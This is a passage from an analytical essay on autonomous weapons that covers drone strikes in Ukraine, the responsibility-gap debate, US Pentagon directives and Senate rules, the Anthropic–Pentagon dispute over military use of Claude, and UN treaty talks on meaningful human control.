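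The attacker decides what a drone's software does when it can no longer navigate, even though a defender who jams the drone helps determine where it lands. The attacker could program it to disarm itself or dive into open ground. The designers of defibrillators and the Patriot crews faced the same question of what a machine should do by default, but every default they considered could lead to deaths. Here the attacker can choose a harmless crash and lose only the drone. An attacker who instead programs a lost drone to strike whatever is below has accepted in advance that it may hit a home.

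### The ten quadcopters of 2024

Ukraine may have used autonomous weapons against people two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 report in New Scientist, in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer described a battlefield test. Ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The magazine describes the test as a one-off. Its later article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The drones had no human oversight once they were switched to a mode people called "Terminator mode".

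The story rests on the account of one manufacturer, which sells drones and so has an interest in people believing that they work. Small Wars Journal says that the strike, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat. But a United Nations panel had reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones against retreating fighters, and that these drones could attack without a data link. The panel did not say whether an autonomous attack had killed anyone.

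If the account is accurate, the quadcopters' software had a much simpler task than distinguishing fighters from civilians, because the people who launched them had set them to attack everything and so treated the whole area as hostile. That assumption might hold for a strip of open ground between two armies, where nearly everyone is a soldier. But such a strip also contains wounded men, medics and soldiers trying to surrender, and drones set to attack everything would attack them too. Ukrainian officials counted several hundred civilians still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024. Whether the test was lawful would depend on exactly where the drones could go, how long they could search and what the commander knew about who was there.

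In Zaporizhzhia, the Molniya looked for a narrow class of object in a city full of people, whereas the quadcopters attacked anything in a place that was supposed to contain only soldiers. If no one can correct the machine in flight, a commander needs both a narrow target profile and an area without civilians.

### Ukraine's tests and its stated policy

*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defense minister for six months until his dismissal in July 2026, as "absolutely convinced" that machines should do the fighting wherever possible, because this preserves soldiers' lives. Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested a drone in Russian-occupied Crimea that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from those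 tests.

Ukraine's military maintains that people still decide whether to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that human oversight remained critical when forces engaged a target, and called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. The pressure, however, is toward greater autonomy. Tsvok, the head of the defense ministry's new AI center, told the Associated Press that AI was "about our survival", according to NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*.

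The tests and the policy are compatible if the Crimean drone is an exception, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, says both armies claim to keep a human in the loop in their battlefield software, but that it is "impossible to find out" how far this is true (*‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

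Even a sincere policy can leave the human with little to do. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, by Мартищенко, quotes a Ukrainian soldier who praises software that detects a target a kilometer away and draws a square around it when the pilot may not be able to see it. A pilot who approves that square is in the loop but, like the officers who approved names from Lavender, has no evidence except the machine's output.

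### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in a 2004 article of that name about machines that learn, such as an elevator controller that adapts to its passengers. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps changing its behavior through experience, so it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for everything it does. Society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

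Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom anyone could fairly punish. Together the two articles support this argument:

1. A person is to blame for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, its programmers and commander lack that control and foresight.
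3. The weapon is not to blame either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame for a wrongful death that such a weapon causes.
5. It is wrong to fight in a way that leaves nobody responsible for the deaths.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

The first premise is widely accepted, and few people would want to prosecute a drone. Most of the dispute concerns premises 2 and 5.

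Premise 2 depends on how independent the weapon is. Sparrow was writing about machines that would choose for their own reasons, and he accepted that an officer who fires an ordinary long-range weapon takes responsibility for the risk that it will go astray. The Molniya is much closer to the ordinary weapon. Its software learned to recognize objects before the flight, and no evidence shows that it kept learning afterward. Its designers might not have been able to predict which tank it would choose, but they knew roughly where it was going and what it would do there.

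### Who could answer for July 6

The programmers' responsibility depends on what they knew. Kushnikov's remark that the software trained in virtual reality suggests that the drone may have crashed because the simulated gas stations lacked the walls, cables and parked trucks around a real one. Obstacle avoidance is a familiar engineering problem. Programmers who knew that the drone was poor at it and told nobody would bear a good deal of blame. If they had reported the weakness, most of the blame would pass to whoever used the drone anyway. Those who trained it to attack propane tanks at gas stations would also have known what kind of place it would be sent to.

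At least two manufacturers were involved. Nvidia made the computer, which sells for a few hundred dollars and which the company describes as a consumer product for students, developers and startups. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia but acknowledges that resellers do, and told Gizmodo that it can't track products after sale. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile made in March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted such exports. This is a reason to check resellers more strictly, but it hardly makes Nvidia responsible for the three deaths, because the company chose neither the weapon nor the target. The drone's maker had more influence, since it combined the computer with an explosive and could test the result.

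The commander bore the most responsibility. Somebody in the Russian forces chose a gas station in a large city as the target, and chose the time of day, the size of the explosive and a weapon still under test. To be responsible, that person needed only to foresee that a drone flying low among buildings might hit one of them and that people would probably be nearby, not which wall it would hit.

The second premise therefore fails here. Nobody could predict which tank the software would select, but that made no difference to the outcome. Critics can more easily find somebody to blame when an army takes less care, so the case for a gap would be stronger if careful people had launched a well-tested drone against an isolated radar and it had attacked a field hospital for reasons no one could reconstruct.

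### Replies to the gap

Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former United States Air Force lawyer, rejects the gap on legal grounds. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to critics of these weapons, he points out that one person must decide how to program such a weapon and another must decide to use it. A commander who sends one into a setting where it can't comply with the law is answerable for doing so. This argument works well when the setting was chosen recklessly, but it is less useful when a lawful launch goes wrong.

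In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He thinks superiors can be responsible because they are in command. A general doesn't control how each soldier carries out an order, but does control whether the attack happens at all. The same is true of a commander who decides whether to launch a drone. Critics may object that a single choice, made before the relevant facts are known, gives the commander little control. But people who fire artillery shells have no more control than this, and few would conclude that nobody is responsible for the harm the shells do.

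Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) argues that either the weapon really makes decisions, in which case it is a moral agent and can be responsible for them, or it doesn't, and everything it does is traceable to people. Sparrow's argument requires a machine that decides enough to excuse its users but not enough to take the blame. Robillard is right that this argument relies too heavily on the word "decision". Yet tracing an act to people doesn't guarantee that any of them was at fault, just as a collapsed bridge is traceable to engineers who may have done everything properly.

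Simpson and Müller accept that conclusion and reject premise 5. They think the crucial question about such weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, not whether somebody is to blame for every death. Engineers build to a tolerance, meaning an accepted rate of failure, and a failure within it may be no one's fault. The public responsibility is to set the tolerance properly and regulate design and manufacture to meet it. This is a sensible way to treat peacetime technology, but war complicates it. An army that replaces pilots with software takes its own people out of danger. If the software makes more mistakes over a city than pilots would, the people who live there bear more risk without benefiting from the army's added safety.

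These replies base responsibility on the decision to impose a risk. Suppose two commanders launch identical drones at identical gas stations, and one drone crashes in an empty lot while the other kills three people. If blame depends on the risk alone, the commanders are equally to blame, and nobody is especially responsible for the three deaths. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that people want someone to deserve punishment for a serious harm, and that robots will often leave this desire unsatisfied. Courts already deal with a similar problem in drunk driving cases. They punish drivers who reach home safely, but punish those who kill someone more severely, although both took the same risk.

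The risk also becomes easier to foresee as the number of launches grows. If each drone has a chance q of hitting something other than its target, the chance that at least one of n drones does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q is 10%. A commander who launches one drone can reasonably expect it not to go astray. With six drones, the chance of at least one stray is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, and with 60 it is 99.8%. Russia sent close to 60 jet-powered drones against Kyiv by day within 48 hours, according to an analyst cited by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. The person who orders such a campaign can't plausibly call a stray drone unforeseeable, even though nobody could say in advance which of the 60 would go astray.

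### Intent in criminal law

A person can be morally to blame for taking a risk without having committed a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Unless the statute provides otherwise, a person intends a result only if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges ruled in 2014 that such knowledge requires virtual certainty.

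Recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) generally does not meet that standard. Other courts have been stricter with commanders. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of willfully attacking civilians, in the case of Stanislav Galić, the general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo.

The gap between risk and certainty matters more with an autonomous weapon, because its user typically knows that it will sometimes err but not when. If each launch has a 10% chance of going astray, a stray is far from a virtual certainty in one launch but almost certain in 60. A prosecutor would still have to show that the law lets judges consider the campaign as a whole and that the commander knew the failure rate.

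The Zaporizhzhia case may avoid much of this difficulty. If the gas station was a civilian object and the planners knew it, they committed the crime of intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object, even if the drone had never arrived. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to kill Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii. The software's role would hardly matter, since it was carrying out the plan. The ICC has already issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, on charges that include directing attacks at civilian objects.

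If the drone had instead been flying to a military recruitment center, which Russia could more easily justify attacking, and had hit the same wall, the commander would not have intended to attack civilians. The three accidental deaths would probably not prove that the commander knew the harm would be clearly excessive. There might therefore be no crime, even though three people had died and the drone had been just as badly tested. A pilot's or gunner's mistake can also kill civilians without being a crime, but AI makes it easier for each person involved to say truthfully that they didn't know what would happen.

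Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes they should have stopped their subordinates from committing. A drone can't commit a crime, so a court couldn't rely on this doctrine and would have to judge the commander's own decision to launch the drone.

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof concludes that autonomous weapons may cause serious violations of the law without anyone having the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. Stretching criminal law to cover such cases would risk punishing people who aren't guilty, so she would have states pay for the harm, much as companies pay for accidents involving dangerous products.

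### What a state owes

State responsibility already works partly in this way. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, even if they exceed their orders. The rules do not generally require proof that anyone was at fault, and the remedy is to stop the violation and repair the harm rather than to imprison somebody. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Russia, also makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Ukraine would therefore not have to find out who wrote the code or pressed the launch button.

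Ukraine would still have to show that Russia had broken a rule. An attack on a civilian gas station would be a clear breach. If the target was lawful, Ukraine could argue that sending an unproven drone into a city, with no means of recalling it, violated the duty to take feasible precautions. Russia might reply that the drone had failed technically, as any weapon can. The answer would depend on how the drone had performed in earlier tests, which only Russia is likely to know.

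Finding a court to hear a claim against Russia is harder than arguing that it is responsible. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the Strasbourg court can't hear cases about a strike in 2026. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the state consents, and Russia hasn't consented to claims of this kind. Families can file claims for deaths with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe created in 2023, but the register only preserves claims and doesn't pay them. Even if compensation were paid, the commander would remain free to launch another drone, so state responsibility can supplement criminal liability but not replace it.

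### A weapon that destroys its own record

An attack drone with no link to an operator destroys its only record when it explodes. The machines discussed earlier all left records that could be examined. A defibrillator's memory survives the shock, the tapes from the Vincennes contradicted its crew's account, and the cameras on Cruise's robotaxi recorded the woman beneath it. A pilot who flies a drone by video also has a copy of the footage, and UN investigators used footage that Russian units had posted online as evidence of the attacks in Kherson.

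Ukraine has evidence about the Molniyas because some failed to explode and Russia had not encrypted their memory. An army will probably correct both mistakes, since a readable module also gives the enemy military information. Without that luck, investigators would have had a crater, some fragments and perhaps a neighbor's phone video, which can show where a drone struck and sometimes what kind it was, but can't distinguish a tank that the software misidentified from a target that a commander chose.

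A useful record would begin before launch. It would include:

- the software version and the objects it had learned to attack or avoid;
- the certainty required for an attack, and what the drone would do if it found no target or lost its way;
- the boundaries of the search area and the time limit;
- the dates of the terrain images and of the intelligence about the target;
- the expected harm to civilians, the test results that the commander had seen, and the commander's name.

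All of this exists on the ground, so the explosion can't destroy it, but the attacker could alter it afterward. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. Before launch, an army could deposit the hash of each mission file with a neutral body without revealing the plan. If the army later had to produce the file, investigators could recalculate the hash to check whether anyone had edited it. This would not prove that the file was originally accurate, and the army could refuse to hand it over.

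Data from the drone's last seconds is harder to preserve. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. In an attack drone, an armored memory card could hold the final images, the software's classifications and the drone's estimated position. But the card would land on enemy territory, so the attacker would want to encrypt it, and the victims could then read it only with the attacker's help. The drone could instead transmit a short burst of data just before impact, when detection no longer matters much. Jamming might block the burst, however, and the attacker would have the only readable copy. A second drone could film the strike, but the footage would show only who was nearby, not why the first drone had selected its target.

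Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who believes Russia uses the daytime attacks on Kyiv to tune its AI guidance and assesses the damage from footage that residents post online. If he is right, the engineers are learning from each strike, while the families of the dead have no access to the settings that caused it.

Ukraine could itself settle some of the open questions about the July 6 attack by letting independent engineers copy the recovered modules, check the list of targets, date the terrain images and look for any instruction to avoid people. If the fatal drone's module survived, its memory might also show whether the software had found a propane tank before the drone reached the wall.

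## United States rules on autonomous weapons

An American commander launching a drone like the one that crashed in Zaporizhzhia would have to follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls it the first major update since 2012. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that the revision added ethical principles and a flow chart for reviews but still did not forbid developing or deploying such weapons. Because the directive is a policy and not a law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

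### Where the directive draws the line

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it doesn't need an operator after activation, whether a human is on the loop or out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, suggest which to attack first and time the shot, as long as the operator selects the targets.

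A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Most of the drones used in Ukraine are therefore easy to classify. A drone that keeps following a target its pilot picked is semi-autonomous, while the quadcopters that reportedly attacked everything they encountered near Bakhmut were autonomous.

The Molniya is harder to classify. If its software would attack any propane tank it recognized, the drone is autonomous, because people had chosen only the type of target. But a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one chosen gas station are a specific target group. The drone would then be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons, although the danger to the people beside the wall would have been the same.

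In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapon" means, and favors updating the definitions. One useful update would be to specify how large an area a weapon may search, and for how long, before its operator no longer counts as having selected the target.

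### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Reviewers consider how people will plan an attack as well as how they will carry it out, so a commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the target type, area and time. The directive therefore permits, in principle, a drone that nobody can recall after launch.

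This flexibility makes sense because a crew facing dozens of missiles can't examine each one as carefully as an officer planning a strike on a house. But the phrase gives an inspector little to measure. For example, it doesn't specify whether 20 seconds is long enough to check a target. The directive also covers only weapons, so it might not apply to software like Lavender unless the software formed part of a weapon system.

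The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. Operators must have clear controls and feedback on the weapon's status. The people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and obey the laws of war. The directive calls for technology that relevant staff can audit, but it doesn't expressly require a weapon to record why it selected each target.

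### Testing and senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and an analysis of unanticipated behavior. Later changes to a weapon require further tests to confirm that its safety features still work. Engineers must also show that they can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. Such tests might have revealed that the Molniya was poor at avoiding buildings. They help only if somebody acts on the results, and the Army had not fully acted on the results for the Patriot.

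Under the directive, designers should minimize failures, which means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive sets no number, so officials must decide how many errors to accept. It also defines an attack as unintended only if it hits something that commanders and operators did not mean to hit. A drone that struck a civilian gas station on its commander's orders would have worked as intended, even though the laws of war would forbid the attack. Testing the drone could not reveal this problem.

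An autonomous weapon that doesn't qualify for an exemption needs senior approval twice:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, limits the time and area of an attack and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
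2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. The reviewers now need evidence from tests, adequate training for operators, a plan for monitoring the weapon in use and a full legal review.

A system must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. But formal development begins only after engineers complete a preliminary design, and the directive does not count tests and experiments as fielding. Officials would therefore have to decide whether a battlefield trial like the one reported near Bakhmut was an experiment or operational use.

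Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through a review. A defense official who was asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons. Secrecy about a weapon's capabilities is understandable, but the Pentagon could publish the number of approvals and rejections without describing any weapon.

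### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive does not apply to mines, even though they fit its definition. It also excludes unguided munitions, manually steered weapons and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, said that other policies already governed cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023). He was then directing the Pentagon office that receives requests for review.

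Other weapons must meet the rules on design and testing but can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as electronic jamming.

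Missile defenses are exempt from senior review because they must react quickly, but this means that a new system like the Patriot could also be exempt, despite the Patriot's errors in 2003.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the responsible officials asks. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The testing requirements and the laws of war still apply, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests were adequate. Commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver during a war, when they have the least time to find faults.

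### The Senate committee's framework

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework that would put much of this policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that most of it came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted it as part of the committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill.

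The framework largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific by adding requirements, only some of which a drone without a radio link could meet.

| Requirement | Could a drone without a radio link meet it? |
|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Only before launch |
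| A way to intervene or terminate | Nobody could intervene, but the software could end the attack at a time limit or boundary |
| A fail-safe that enables manual control | No, unless the drone had another link, such as a fiber-optic cable |
| Monitoring data for controllers | Not during the flight |
| Records of target selection data and logic | The army could keep the settings, but the explosion would probably destroy the final images and classifications |
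| Realistic testing | Yes |
| Compliance with the laws of war | Possibly, with a narrow target profile and an area without civilians |
| Reports to an incident repository | Yes, for failures that the army learned about |
| No AI decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Yes, if the drone carried conventional explosives |

The effect of a legal requirement for human supervision would depend on whether the link to the operator had to work throughout the attack. If a drone only needed to have a radio when it took off, jamming could cut off the operator and the drone could continue unsupervised despite the requirement. If the link had to keep working, the drone would have to break off whenever it lost contact, and armies would lose one of their main reasons for building such weapons. A fiber-optic cable avoids jamming, but it limits how far the drone can fly.

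The record-keeping rule would fill a gap in the directive if the record survived. The repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A similar system might have warned more Patriot crews about false missile tracks before the Tornado was lost. But an army that launches a drone without a communications link may never learn that the drone narrowly missed a house.

The nuclear ban is the clearest limit, since it forbids using AI or autonomy for any decision to start a launch or detonation. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. It also would not prevent a president from ordering a launch because software had wrongly detected an attack, since a person would have made that decision, even though automation bias could have influenced it.

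### The framework in December 2026

The framework did not become law with the committee's approval. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the defense bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. It was still a bill when Carter described its contents the next day in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (2026).

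The bill's research and testing title has no section on a general framework for autonomous weapons, although it has a narrower one on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Lawmakers could still put the framework elsewhere in the bill. Unless Congress enacts it, the Pentagon's directive will keep setting most of the limits.

### A new command and a smaller testing office

The Pentagon is reorganizing to use more drones. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Senate committee had recommended a similar command in June.

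*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October 1. A new combatant command requires legislation, but the memo states that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". That wording emphasizes speed and cost, but the new command would still have to follow the directive, which applies to every combatant command.

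The Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate framework would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The December bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and annual reports, so its drafters expect the office to continue. But the section doesn't show how much testing the office will be able to oversee.

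If a commander will accept one stray drone in 1,000 launches, testers need about 3,000 flights without a stray to show with 95% confidence that a drone is at least that reliable, by the same calculation used for robotaxis. With only 1,000 such flights, they could show only that the rate was below about three in 1,000. Over 10,000 launches, that could mean 30 strays instead of the 10 the commander expected. A smaller office need not mean proportionately fewer flights, because the military services run many tests themselves, but it would leave fewer independent staff to check whether the tests were realistic.

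### Anthropic and the Pentagon: reliability

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether a supplier should limit how the military uses its AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and Anthropic refused the clause on February 26.

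The next day President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later said Anthropic's refusal to permit the two uses had prompted the designation.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes emails in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, based this view on the company's training and testing of its models. He wrote that the proposed limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not doubts about the military's expertise. In a public statement, he said that some uses were beyond what "today’s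 technology can safely and reliably do".

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He did not call the models unsafe. The department tests each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. It could therefore reply that allowing all lawful uses would not put Claude in control of a weapon, because its own testers and reviewers would still have to approve that use.

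In a Pentagon memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court found that Anthropic had no access to models it had delivered. If such models are easy to manipulate, that is a reason not to give any company's model control of a weapon.

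Anthropic knows its models well, but its judgment was only about Claude. The software in the Molniya probably had a much narrower task, so evidence about one has little bearing on the other. Amodei's argument also depended on the technology of early 2026 and could weaken as models improve. Error rates from realistic tests of a particular weapon would be more useful than either side's general statements.

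### Anthropic and the Pentagon: who decides

The Pentagon's other argument concerns who controls military operations, regardless of how reliable the technology is. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that control of the military belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for missions that depend on its technology.

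Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's limits existed only as contract terms, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the company could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude.

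The sharpest disagreement was over a meeting on December 4, 2025. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials to expect to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, his concern about a veto was reasonable, because an urgent operation might have depended on an executive's answer. A fixed prohibition does not create that dependence, because commanders know about it in advance and can buy another product.

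The state has a stronger claim than its suppliers to decide how its forces fight, because voters and lawmakers can hold officials accountable but can't dismiss a supplier's executives. That claim doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for every lawful purpose, though a refusal would be harder to defend if only one company could supply something essential, or if all the suppliers refused together. But relying on "any lawful use" also leaves much to the Pentagon, which can rewrite or waive the directive that sets many of the American limits on autonomous weapons. A law such as the Senate framework would let elected representatives set limits that neither a supplier nor the Pentagon could change alone.

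### The court rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the federal district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet one law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

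On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

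Both cases concerned the government's power to exclude the company, not whether Claude could reliably choose a target. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

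## The United Nations talks on a treaty

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states include the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine. They decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. According to FIIA, a Finnish foreign policy institute, the UN Secretary-General urged states in 2023 to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. By December 2026, states had not begun negotiating one.

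### From a campaign phrase to diplomatic wording

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. It starts from two arrangements that almost everyone would reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. Anyone who rejects both must think that some human control is necessary and that pressing a button isn't enough. B.'s account of approving names from Lavender comes close to the second.

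In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what such control would require. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the surroundings. People must be able to exercise judgment and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable.

Many governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", but the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive. HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) treats human control as an emerging norm, although CCW members have never agreed to call it "meaningful". In 2019 the members adopted guiding principles. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* says these affirm that the laws of war apply and that people remain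 responsible for decisions about using these weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that by 2025 the members were debating "context-appropriate human control and judgment". UNODA lists a side event on the retreat from "meaningful" at the experts' final session in September 2026.

Neither adjective is exact, but "meaningful" at least suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, while a government could cite almost any context to justify very little control.

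### Two conditions for control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions:

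1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The "system" includes the people and procedures around the machine.
2. **Tracing.** The system's actions must be traceable to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

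Tracking resembles Nozick's test for knowledge, which Devitt applied to drones. A weapon must hit the right target and must also hold fire if there is a good reason to.

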